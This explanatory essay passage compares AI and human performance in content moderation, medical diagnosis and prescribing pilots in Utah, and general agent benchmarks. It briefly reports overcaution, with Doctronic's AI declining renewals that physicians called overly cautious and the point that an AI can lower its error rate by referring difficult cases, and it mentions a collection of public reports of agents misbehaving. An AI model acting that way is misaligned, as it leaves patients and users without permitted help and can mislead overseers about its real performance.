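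Moderators disagree even under a fixed rule. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. If each of those posts has a right answer, one of the two moderators must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 29% and average at least 14.5%. In another study the paper cites, a majority of coders called 5% of 24,000 tweets hate speech, but all the coders agreed on that label for only 1.3% of the tweets.

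### Correcting a score for disagreement

When raters disagree, researchers usually treat the majority vote as the right answer. Suppose three raters judge five comments, and a classifier (software that labels comments as toxic or acceptable) matches the majority every time.

| Comment | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
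| B | Toxic | Toxic | Fine | Toxic |
| C | Toxic | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| D | Fine | Fine | Toxic | Fine |
| E | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |

The classifier matches the majority on all five comments, but it agrees with only 12 of the raters' 15 individual opinions, or 80%. No classifier could do better, because it has to give one answer per comment and the raters are split on three of the five.

Gordon and colleagues' method compares a classifier with individual opinions in this way, after allowing for slips. People sometimes give a different answer when asked about the same comment twice. The researchers estimate how often this happens and use the estimate to work out each rater's settled opinion, the answer that rater would give most of the time. If rater 3's verdict on comment D was a slip, for example, the classifier agrees with 13 of the 15 settled opinions.

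Published models had reached an AUC of 0.95 on a collection of online comments when scored against combined verdicts. Gordon and colleagues found that after their correction, even a classifier that predicted every combined verdict perfectly would reach only 0.73. (In the small example, the AUC falls from 1 to 0.79.) The drop comes from disagreement among the raters, so better software could do little to reduce it. The same correction hardly changed the scores on tasks such as recognising objects in photographs.

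Trained moderators with a detailed rulebook might agree more than the raters in such collections, who are often members of the public, but the Reddit figures suggest they would still often disagree. Gordon and colleagues also cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

A classifier can pass a parity test here just by matching the majority of raters. In the example, two randomly chosen raters agree on a comment 60% of the time, while the classifier agrees with a randomly chosen rater 80% of the time, so by that measure it is better than a person. But it disagrees with rater 3 on two comments out of five, which matters if rater 3 belongs to the group the comments attack. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification across diverse communities* (2023) describes research in which Black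 and LGBTQ raters considered comments more toxic than other raters did.

A platform can instead choose openly whose opinions count. *Jury Learning* (2022) describes a system that predicts how individual raters would vote and lets the platform pick the mix of people on the "jury". According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, moderators who tried it picked juries more diverse than the full pool of raters, which changed 14% of the decisions. Two fairly run parity tests of the same AI could therefore easily reach opposite results if they used different raters.

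### Accuracy on real posts

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared people with language models that process images and text at spotting content advertisers want to avoid. People had higher F1 scores in every category. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that break the rule, with recall, another name for sensitivity. Google's Gemini models caught more of the unwanted content than OpenAI's GPT-4o but raised more false alarms. These models are now old, so the human lead may have shrunk or disappeared.

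Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in September 2022. The researchers then ran several classifiers and a newer language model, GPT-5.1, on the tweets. None could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many that were not hateful.

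The main difficulty is that hate speech is rare. Of every 10,000 tweets, only 29 (0.29%) were hateful, and about 15 of those were among the 320 (3.2%) that the best classifiers scored highest. A platform that automatically removed all 320 would delete about 305 tweets that were not hateful and still miss about half of the hateful ones. This problem would not show up in a test set where a third of the posts are hateful.

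These results don't show that people are more accurate than the software, because people decided which answers counted as correct, and Tonneau and colleagues describe agreement between human annotators as only moderate.

Results also differ between languages, so, as with chest X-rays, a good average can hide poor results for a particular group. In Tonneau and colleagues' test, the software did worst in non-European languages, and worse in English than in several other European ones. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a moderation classifier built for Singapore, had F1 scores of about 88 out of 100 for Chinese and Singlish (the local form of English), 78 for Malay and 67 for Tamil.

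But human moderation is uneven across languages too. Tonneau and colleagues simulated what Twitter's reported number of moderators could achieve if they reviewed the highest-scoring tweets first. In the simulation, English, French and German speakers got some protection, while hate in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese went almost unchecked. A mediocre AI might improve on the existing moderation in those languages, much as an imperfect eye test helps patients who would otherwise have none.

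### Mistakes that people and software make differently

In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that hate speech classifiers were more likely to flag tweets in African American English as offensive. The classifiers had picked up this bias from human labels. A parity test that used the same kind of labels as its answer key would count many of these flags as correct.

Software also has trouble with context. Many of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues' classifiers wrongly rated as most hateful were crude or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. Others quoted hateful language in order to criticise it, and classifiers can misread sarcasm in the same way. A 2024 study by Lee, Gligorić and colleagues found that both moderation algorithms and ordinary users of a neighbourhood platform disproportionately flagged posts in which people described racism they had experienced.

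Users also learn to get around a filter with odd spellings, code words and emoji. If every post passes through the same software, a spelling that works once will work everywhere until the company updates the model. A model that matched human moderators on last year's posts may therefore not match them on this year's. Meta (2026) argues that its newer AI adapts well to changing slang, and that machines are better suited than people to work such as catching scams and drug sales, where offenders constantly change tactics. This is plausible because updating one model is probably quicker than retraining thousands of moderators, although someone still has to notice a new tactic before the model can be updated to catch it.

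The biggest difference is in how errors cluster. Suppose 10,000 people share the same video as evidence of a war crime, and a human moderator and an AI each have a 10% chance of wrongly removing it. If different moderators review the copies independently, they will remove about 1,000, and people can still find the video. The AI will usually leave every copy up, but one time in ten it will remove all 10,000. The average number of wrongful removals is the same, but only the AI has a realistic chance of removing every copy.

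Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a real case of such correlated errors, when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. If a platform normally makes a million such mistakes a day, doubling them for three days adds 3 million but raises the quarterly total by only about 3%, so the problem would be easy to miss in a quarterly average. But once engineers find the fault, they can correct it and restore all the posts at once, which is much harder with thousands of separate human misjudgements.

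### Wrongful removal and harm left online

The table shows three ways of moderating a million posts, of which 3,000 break the rules. The numbers are invented.

| | Harmful posts left up | Acceptable posts removed | Total errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human moderators | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 91% |
| AI that removes more | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 74% |
| AI that removes only the clearest cases | 2,900 | 5 | 2,905 | 95% |

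The first AI makes the same number of errors as the moderators, so it would pass a parity test based on totals. But it silences five times as many people who broke no rule, and leaves up a fifth as much harmful content. Whether that is an improvement depends on the type of content. Nearly everyone would accept the extra removals for child abuse images, but many people would not accept them for political insults.

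The second AI has the highest precision because it removes hardly anything. This is a drawback of enforcement precision, the error rate that Meta publishes. Meta first released worldwide figures in December 2025, when about one removal in ten was a mistake. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision in the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta also points out that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content, but that figure is low mainly because Meta removes so little. If users posted 200 billion items in a quarter, wrongly removing even 0.05% of them would be 100 million mistakes.

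A platform that wrongly removes fewer posts can also leave more harmful ones up. In 2025 Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes after relaxing its rules, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that violent content, bullying and harassment had increased on Facebook. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in mistakes in the United States at more than 75%.

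Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online five months later. Tweets calling for violence were no more likely to be gone than other hateful tweets. An AI that matched this record would be a poor moderator. The record also depends on how many moderators Twitter employed and what it asked them to do, so it is a weak measure of how well a person judges a post.

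Meta tracks the harm left online by estimating prevalence, which is how common rule-breaking content is. Human reviewers have labelled samples for these estimates, but in March 2026 Meta said it would start using AI for the measurement as well. In its next report, Meta credited language models with cutting the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. That may be a real improvement, but if similar models both remove posts and measure what remains, the estimate will leave out any violations that both miss. People would need to label at least a random part of the sample to find those violations.

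### Replacing reviewers with AI

Meta said in March 2026 that it would deploy its newer AI once the systems "consistently perform better than our current methods". This standard is stricter than parity because the AI must outperform the existing mix of people and older software. But Meta chooses the test posts and the measure, and decides which answers count as right.

Meta's published results are also selective. Meta reported that in early tests the AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. It also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The scam figure leaves out any scams that the teams caught and the AI missed. Both results concern offences that people probably agree on fairly well once they have the facts. Meta gave no comparable result for hate speech or harassment.

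Platforms are already replacing human moderators with AI. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported in June that AI was doing half of Meta's content review. Meta's target is more than 90% for some formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta says people will still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. TikTok cut hundreds of jobs in a similar move in October 2024, according to a Reuters report cited by Tonneau and colleagues.

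Tonneau and colleagues argue against fully automating moderation. In their simulation, software ranks tweets and people decide what to remove. Preventing 80% of users' exposure to hateful tweets in English this way would cost at most about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. They call this estimate conservative, although it assumes that moderators act soon after a tweet appears.

The Oversight Board has criticised Meta's rules on AI deepfakes. *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (Bell, 2026) reported in September that the board wants Meta to prioritise AI-generated content when users report it. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video of a local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. An AI that agreed with Meta's original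 decision would have matched the company's standard but been wrong by the board's. The board is also reviewing, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more disclosure. Large platforms must report on their moderation twice a year, as Social Media Today notes. The reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. The Act does not require matching figures for human moderators, so a platform can comply without showing how its AI compares with them. The breakdown also leaves out Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, the three non-European languages in Tonneau and colleagues' study. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaching transparency obligations.

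### Harm to moderators

Moderators spend their working days looking at violence, abuse and hatred. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by APC, an international network that campaigns on internet rights, describes an industry that relies on underpaid workers and "outsourced trauma". APC still opposes Meta's cuts because it expects weaker moderation to do the most damage in countries where online hatred has already led to persecution offline.

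A comparison of error rates leaves out the harm to moderators. Meta says AI should take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, and sparing moderators that work seems a good reason to accept an AI that is slightly less accurate on such material. An appeal can restore a video that the AI removed by mistake, but a moderator who watches hundreds of killings may suffer for years. The argument is weaker for posts that are merely rude or misleading, because reviewing them does less harm.

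Using AI to select posts for human review does not necessarily protect reviewers from upsetting content. In the example of 10,000 tweets, about 4.5% of the 320 highest-scoring tweets are hateful, roughly 16 times the share in a random sample. Each tweet a moderator opens is therefore more likely to be upsetting, even if the moderator opens fewer tweets in total.

### Agreement without a right answer

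Governments face a similar problem when they evaluate bids for contracts, because there is no official list of correct scores. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the University of Ottawa, describes a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. The developers gave it the bid and the scoring rules but did not train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with people by copying them. On 200 synthetic bids, AI-human pairs were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for human pairs.

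The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than one bid in 200. If each bid counts as a single judgement, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.5 points in the AI's favour to 3.1 points against it. AI-human pairs could therefore be inconsistent twice as often as human pairs. The 5% tolerance was also lenient. The paper's results suggest that it applies to the AI-human rate itself, but even then, AI-human pairs could have been inconsistent two thirds more often than human pairs and still passed.

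Measuring inconsistency can still be useful. If the rate had been 15%, the government would have known that replacing a reviewer was changing the outcome of many bids. A low rate suggests that bidders will get similar scores under either arrangement. This matters for fairness, although a low rate can't show that the scores are right.

A lower inconsistency rate is not always better, because a government pays for a second reviewer partly to catch what the first one misses. An AI that always agreed with its human partner would have a rate of zero but would catch none of that partner's mistakes.

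Planting known faults in some of the bids would give a better test, because for those faults, at least, there is a right answer. The researchers were already writing synthetic bids, so they could have left out a required certificate or added up the costs wrongly, then counted how many faults each reviewer caught.

Platforms could do much the same with posts on which almost all raters agree, such as open calls for violence. Tonneau and colleagues found that annotators agreed most about extreme hate, so if an AI misses more of it than moderators do, the platform cannot blame the subjectivity of the task. For posts that divide people, platforms could publish how often the AI and the moderators agree with each group of raters. Users and regulators could then debate whose judgement the rule should follow.

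## Medical chatbots and AI prescribing: comparing the AI alone, the doctor and the two together

A language model can help a doctor reach a diagnosis, answer a patient's questions at home or, in pilot schemes in Utah, prescribe medicine. A model that looks excellent when researchers test it alone may make almost no difference when doctors use it.

### One experiment, three verdicts

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 physicians to work through written descriptions of difficult cases. They randomly assigned some to use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources and the rest to use those sources alone. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 24 of the 50 were still in specialist training, and each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Experts who did not know which physicians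 had used GPT-4 marked the answers, giving credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone.

| Comparison | Median scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone against physicians without it | 92% and 74% | GPT-4 better |
| Physicians with GPT-4 against physicians without it | 76% and 74% | No measurable difference |
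| Physicians with GPT-4 against GPT-4 alone | 76% and 92% | Physicians with GPT-4 worse |

GPT-4 alone would pass a human-parity test here, but a hospital that bought it for its doctors to use might gain nothing. GPT-4's lead over unaided physicians is less certain than the medians suggest. Sánchez puts it at 16 points after adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30. The interval for the benefit of giving physicians GPT-4 runs from −4 to 8 points, which rules out a large improvement but not a modest one.

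Written cases also suit a language model because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and picked out the facts worth recording, which is a large part of a doctor's job. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger. They would probably score higher alone, but doctors using them might not.

Doctors did benefit from GPT-4 in a similar trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. In it, 92 physicians read five cases and decided what to do for each patient, rather than making a diagnosis. Those with access to GPT-4 scored roughly 6 points higher than those without. Perhaps doctors find it easier to add a useful test or precaution the model suggests than to give up their first diagnosis.

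### Why a doctor can make the AI's answers worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). That would put the average combination at about the 41st percentile of results from the better one alone.

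Comparing a doctor-AI pair with whichever of the two scores higher alone is a demanding test. The pair can fail it and still beat doctors working without AI, which may be all a hospital wants. Chance also inflates the higher score. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time, and each measured score is typically off by 3 points. The higher of the two scores will average almost 82%, so a pair that is also right 80% of the time will seem to fall short.

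Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better than people. Some arithmetic shows why this might happen. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a doctor who has the final say corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but spoils a share *f* of its right ones. The pair is then right in a share

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

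of cases, and it beats the AI alone only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

A doctor who corrects half of an AI's wrong answers and changes a tenth of its right ones to wrong ones would raise accuracy from 60% to 74% with a weaker AI, but lower it from 90% to 86% with a stronger one. To improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time, the doctor would have to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the doctor would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

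A doctor and an AI together can be safer than the AI alone even when they are less accurate. This would be true if the mistakes the doctor catches would have killed someone and the ones the doctor introduces lead only to an unnecessary blood test. The AI's higher accuracy is therefore not enough reason for hospitals to remove the doctor.

Doctors can ignore an AI's correct answers, as the arbitrators in British breast screening did, and automation bias can keep them from correcting its wrong ones. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians in their trial stuck to their first impressions, dismissed correct suggestions or wrote poor prompts. Sánchez notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

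The model may also never receive the information it needs. This is a particular danger when patients use a chatbot alone, because they may not know which facts matter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on AI prescription renewals lists several facts that patients might not volunteer, including new kidney disease, a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder and pregnancy.

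Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice 95% of the time when patients mention the decisive symptom and 30% of the time when they don't. If 60% of patients mention it, the chatbot gives the right advice 69% of the time. If 80% of the patients who get the right advice follow it, about 55% of all patients both get the right advice and follow it. The same chatbot would score 95% on a test of written cases that all include the symptom.

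### Renewing prescriptions with AI

Utah's AI office can set aside state rules for one company's product for up to a year at a time, with the approval of the agency that regulates the field. In October 2025 the office agreed to let Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot, renew prescriptions with AI. The first term ran until October 2026, and the state can extend it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the AI handles prescription renewals. Patients prove their identity and photograph an old label or pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can renew about 190 common medicines but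 cannot start a new one, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

In its proposal, Doctronic said its AI's treatment plan had matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. That figure comes from 500 urgent-care video or online visits, not from renewals. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a long-term medicine still suits the patient. Two of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the visits. In most of the other visits, therefore, either both diagnoses called for the same treatment or the standard for counting plans as matching was lenient.

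Results from actual renewals are less flattering. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months, during which physicians checked every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the AI declined to renew, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called the other 31% overly cautious. If these percentages apply to all requests, every 100 requests break down roughly like this:

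| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI renews | 66 | 6 |
| AI passes the case to a physician | 9 | 19 |

Overall, the AI and the first physician agreed on about 85 requests in 100. But physicians would have renewed about 75 of the 100, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with them 75% of the time without examining anyone. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 if two parties agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Here it is

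$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.6$$

where 0.61 is the agreement that chance would produce if the AI renewed 72% of requests and physicians 75%. The AI was clearly distinguishing between patients, though not as well as 91% or 99.2% might suggest.

Doctronic also reports that 97% of renewals were appropriate, counting a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. Out of every 100 renewals, the first physician questioned 9 and the second approved 6 of those. If the second physician had instead read all 100 and also questioned 9, including the 3 that both doubted, only 85 would have had both physicians' approval. The 97% figure is reasonable if the first physician was usually too strict, but a second review limited to questioned renewals could raise the score and not lower it.

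### Agreement is not safety

An agreement rate gives every disagreement equal weight. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could respond to the overly cautious decisions by tuning the system to approve more medicines. If all 9 of those decisions became renewals, agreement would rise from 85 to 94 in 100, but the system would still make the 6 renewals that physicians had questioned. Those 6 errors are more worrying, because a needless referral usually only takes up the patient's time.

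An agreement rate cannot detect mistakes that the AI and the physician share. Such mistakes are a particular risk here because the reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent hospital stay, the physician might not know about it either, and both could approve a medicine that the hospital had stopped. The reviewers were also employed by Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

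An agreement rate also falls when the AI is right and the physician is wrong. In Doctronic's urgent-care study, experts preferred the AI's judgement in 36.1% of the cases where its diagnosis differed from the clinician's.

Measuring safety requires following the patients. Suppose one ordinary renewal in 1,000 leads to serious harm, and the state will tolerate at most one additional case per 1,000 when the AI handles renewals. By the formula used for subgroups in chest X-rays, a randomised trial would need about 15,700 renewals in each arm. An early pilot would have far fewer, but an AI that renews common medicines across a whole state could reach that number.

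About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident to the office. Physicians were still authorising every renewal, so this record covers the AI and a physician together and is little evidence of how many patients the AI would have harmed alone. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

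In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician reviewed every renewal in the first phase. This was a good answer about patients at the time, but the pilot is meant to test whether physicians can stop reviewing every renewal.

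### Which existing service should the AI match?

Critics of the pilot objected that Doctronic's AI did not have patients' full medical records. In its memorandum, the state replied that requiring full records would hold the AI to "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels". It said that Utah pharmacists can already give a short emergency refill from pharmacy records alone, telehealth doctors renew medicines for patients they have never met, and busy clinics approve requests with little individual review.

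The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy then conceded much of the critics' case. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Missing records also matter most for long-term medicines, since the right dose may depend on how the patient's kidneys or blood pressure have changed. The comparison with an emergency refill is also weak because such a refill covers a gap of about a month until the patient can reach a doctor, while the AI can replace the doctor's renewal.

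The office decided to encourage access to records without requiring it, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also argued that the list of medicines already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed that patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure medicine on the list, have a recent blood test on file. It also proposed that the state remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list, and the state later did so.

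For someone who would otherwise run out of pills, the relevant alternative to an AI renewal may be no renewal. The memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. An AI that renews prescriptions can prevent only the deaths caused by trouble getting a renewal. It won't help people who forget their pills, can't afford them or dislike the side effects.

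### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that goes further by letting Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for mild or moderate acne. The AI examines photographs of an adult's face and asks about their health. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from creams and other skin treatments that the state has approved in advance. Fixed rules, which the state calls hard stops, make it refuse or refer certain patients, including those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

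Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). As with Doctronic, that figure depends on how varied the cases were. If any doctor would prescribe the same cream to 90% of patients with mild acne, a program that always chose that cream would reach 90% agreement.

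Physicians' review of the AI will become lighter in stages. Published accounts of those stages differ. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state's own account, describes stricter review at the start.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | State's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
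| 2 | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, with physicians reviewing its decisions daily | Physicians review decisions weekly |
| 3 | Physicians review a weekly sample | Physicians review at least 10% each month, plus every reported harm |

Under the state's version, the company can apply to leave the first stage only after the AI has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no hard stops across hundreds of cases. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the first 100 patients were "really critically important", on top of the more than 10,000 cases the company had already tested.

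### How rare an error can reviewers find?

A sample of 100 patients is enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. The table uses the rule of three and assumes that physicians recognise every serious error they see. The Doctronic rows are based on the company's original agreement, under which physicians would check renewals for 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards.

| Cases reviewed | Highest error rate compatible with seeing none (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing any error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
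|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 10% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 (Nolla, second stage) | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,000 (Doctronic, second phase) | 0.3% | 63% |

If physicians notice only half of the serious errors in front of them, the rates in the middle column double.

Doctronic's original 250 cases also covered about 190 medicines, so an average medicine would have come up once or twice and some probably not at all. The state now requires 250 renewals for each group of medicines before that group can move to the second phase. This is an improvement, but in a group of 30 medicines, each would still average only about eight renewals, and a mistake that affects only one drug could easily go unnoticed.

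The requirement that Nolla's AI miss no hard stops is a better safety test than the 95% agreement rate, because it separates dangerous errors from differences of taste. But how much a pass shows depends on how many patients should trigger a hard stop. If 30 of 600 patients should, and the AI catches all 30, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. The company could learn more by adding simulated patients who should trigger a hard stop, much as governments could plant faults in bids to test reviewers.

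Sampling becomes even weaker once the AI prescribes alone. Suppose it issues 200 prescriptions a week and physicians review 20. A fault that affects one prescription in 1,000 would harm someone about every five weeks, but reviewers would see it only about once a year. Sampling is much better at catching a sudden, widespread failure. If an update caused errors in 5% of prescriptions, the first week's sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one faulty prescription.

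The state relies on reports of harm as well as samples. Companies in pilots like Nolla's must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the AI then can't prescribe independently until the state is satisfied. These reports can reveal rare errors that a sample would miss, provided that patients recognise the harm and connect it with the prescription. Patients can easily connect a skin reaction with a new cream, but not a stroke with an unsuitable renewal months earlier.

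This amount of evidence may be enough for acne creams, since most mistakes with them cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, and the patient can stop using them. But Doctronic's medicines also include blood thinners, for which an error rate of 0.3% could lead to deaths. The state says it demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. A fixed number of cases for every group of medicines does not provide that extra evidence, although the memorandum also proposed extra questions and regular physician visits for patients on blood thinners.

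### Choosing what to compare

To evaluate a chatbot that advises the public, researchers should compare people using it with similar people using whatever they would otherwise use, such as a search engine or a telephone helpline. They should measure what people do next, for example whether those with signs of a heart attack call an ambulance. Testing the model alone is still a worthwhile and cheap first step, because a model that fails on complete written cases is unlikely to do better with a frightened patient's incomplete description.

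If a doctor makes the final decision, the main comparison should be of doctors with the AI and doctors without it, as in MASAI. A third arm with the AI alone would show whether the doctor's review, as currently done, helps. If review lowers accuracy, as it might have in Goh's trial, a hospital could ask doctors to focus on cases where the AI's confidence is low or a mistake would be dangerous.

When nobody checks the AI's decision before it takes effect, the AI has to pass the test without a doctor's help, as IDx-DR did. The test should also count what happens to patients the AI refuses, because an AI can cut its own error rate by referring every difficult case to a physician. Doctronic's AI referred 28% of its cases. If those patients wait weeks for an appointment and run out of medicine, the harm should count against the service even though the AI made no mistake.

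In Utah's AI prescribing pilots, every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, including those that no physician reads before they reach the pharmacy. This gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible. But if a regulator took the name as evidence of supervision, it would be judging the doctor and the AI together when the AI alone had made the decision.

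## General-purpose AI agents: which human and which job to compare with

A general-purpose agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account and a program for running code. Someone gives it a goal, and it works through the steps with little supervision, sometimes for hours. In one morning it might reconcile a company's accounts, repair its website and answer customers' complaints. It could sensibly be compared with an accountant on the first job, a programmer on the second and a customer service worker on the third, but hardly anyone does all three. The company may also run a thousand copies at once, each working faster than a person.

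Agents also lack a common unit of exposure, such as the miles used for cars or the flight hours used for aircraft. A "task" can mean renaming a file or running an advertising campaign, so the number of errors per task depends on how someone divides the work. Errors per hour is no better a measure, because an agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person a day.

Without such a unit, nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, of which its software rated 121 as severe. The reports are unverified, and even if they are all true, they could have come from a million tasks or ten billion. There is also no matching count for people.

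### GDPval: comparing finished work

OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a different professional for each kind of work. It covers 44 mostly computer-based occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked human and AI products without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

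In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. Because ties count in the model's favour, parity is above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 55%. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so, as in content moderation, there was often no single right answer.

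Those models are now well behind the best. More recently, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. This is consistent with GDPval, since a model can win half of its comparisons on self-contained assignments and still fall short of what an employer needs.

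GDPval gives full instructions for each task and leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with colleagues. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, leaving the model to work out where to find the data. GDPval therefore compares AI with professionals on clearly briefed tasks, which are only part of an employee's job.

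GDPval also provides little evidence about harm, because graders chose the better product without estimating how much harm the worse one would do. Patwardhan and colleagues did ask experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's failures. The experts rated about 3% of its losing products catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, as its win rate of 39% suggests, about one in 55 of all its products was catastrophic. The experts did not rate the professionals' losing work in the same way, so the comparable human rate is unknown.

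Even rare catastrophes could cancel out the savings from using AI. A task took an average of $361 of a professional's time. Trying GPT-5 first, reviewing the result and redoing the work if necessary cut the cost to about $306, a saving of $55 per task. If reviewers missed a tenth of the catastrophic mistakes, one task in 550 would go out with such a mistake. The saving would then disappear if the average catastrophe cost more than about $30,000, unless professionals working alone make similar mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of savings leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

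### METR: measuring tasks by human working time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate comes from fitting a curve of the form

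$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

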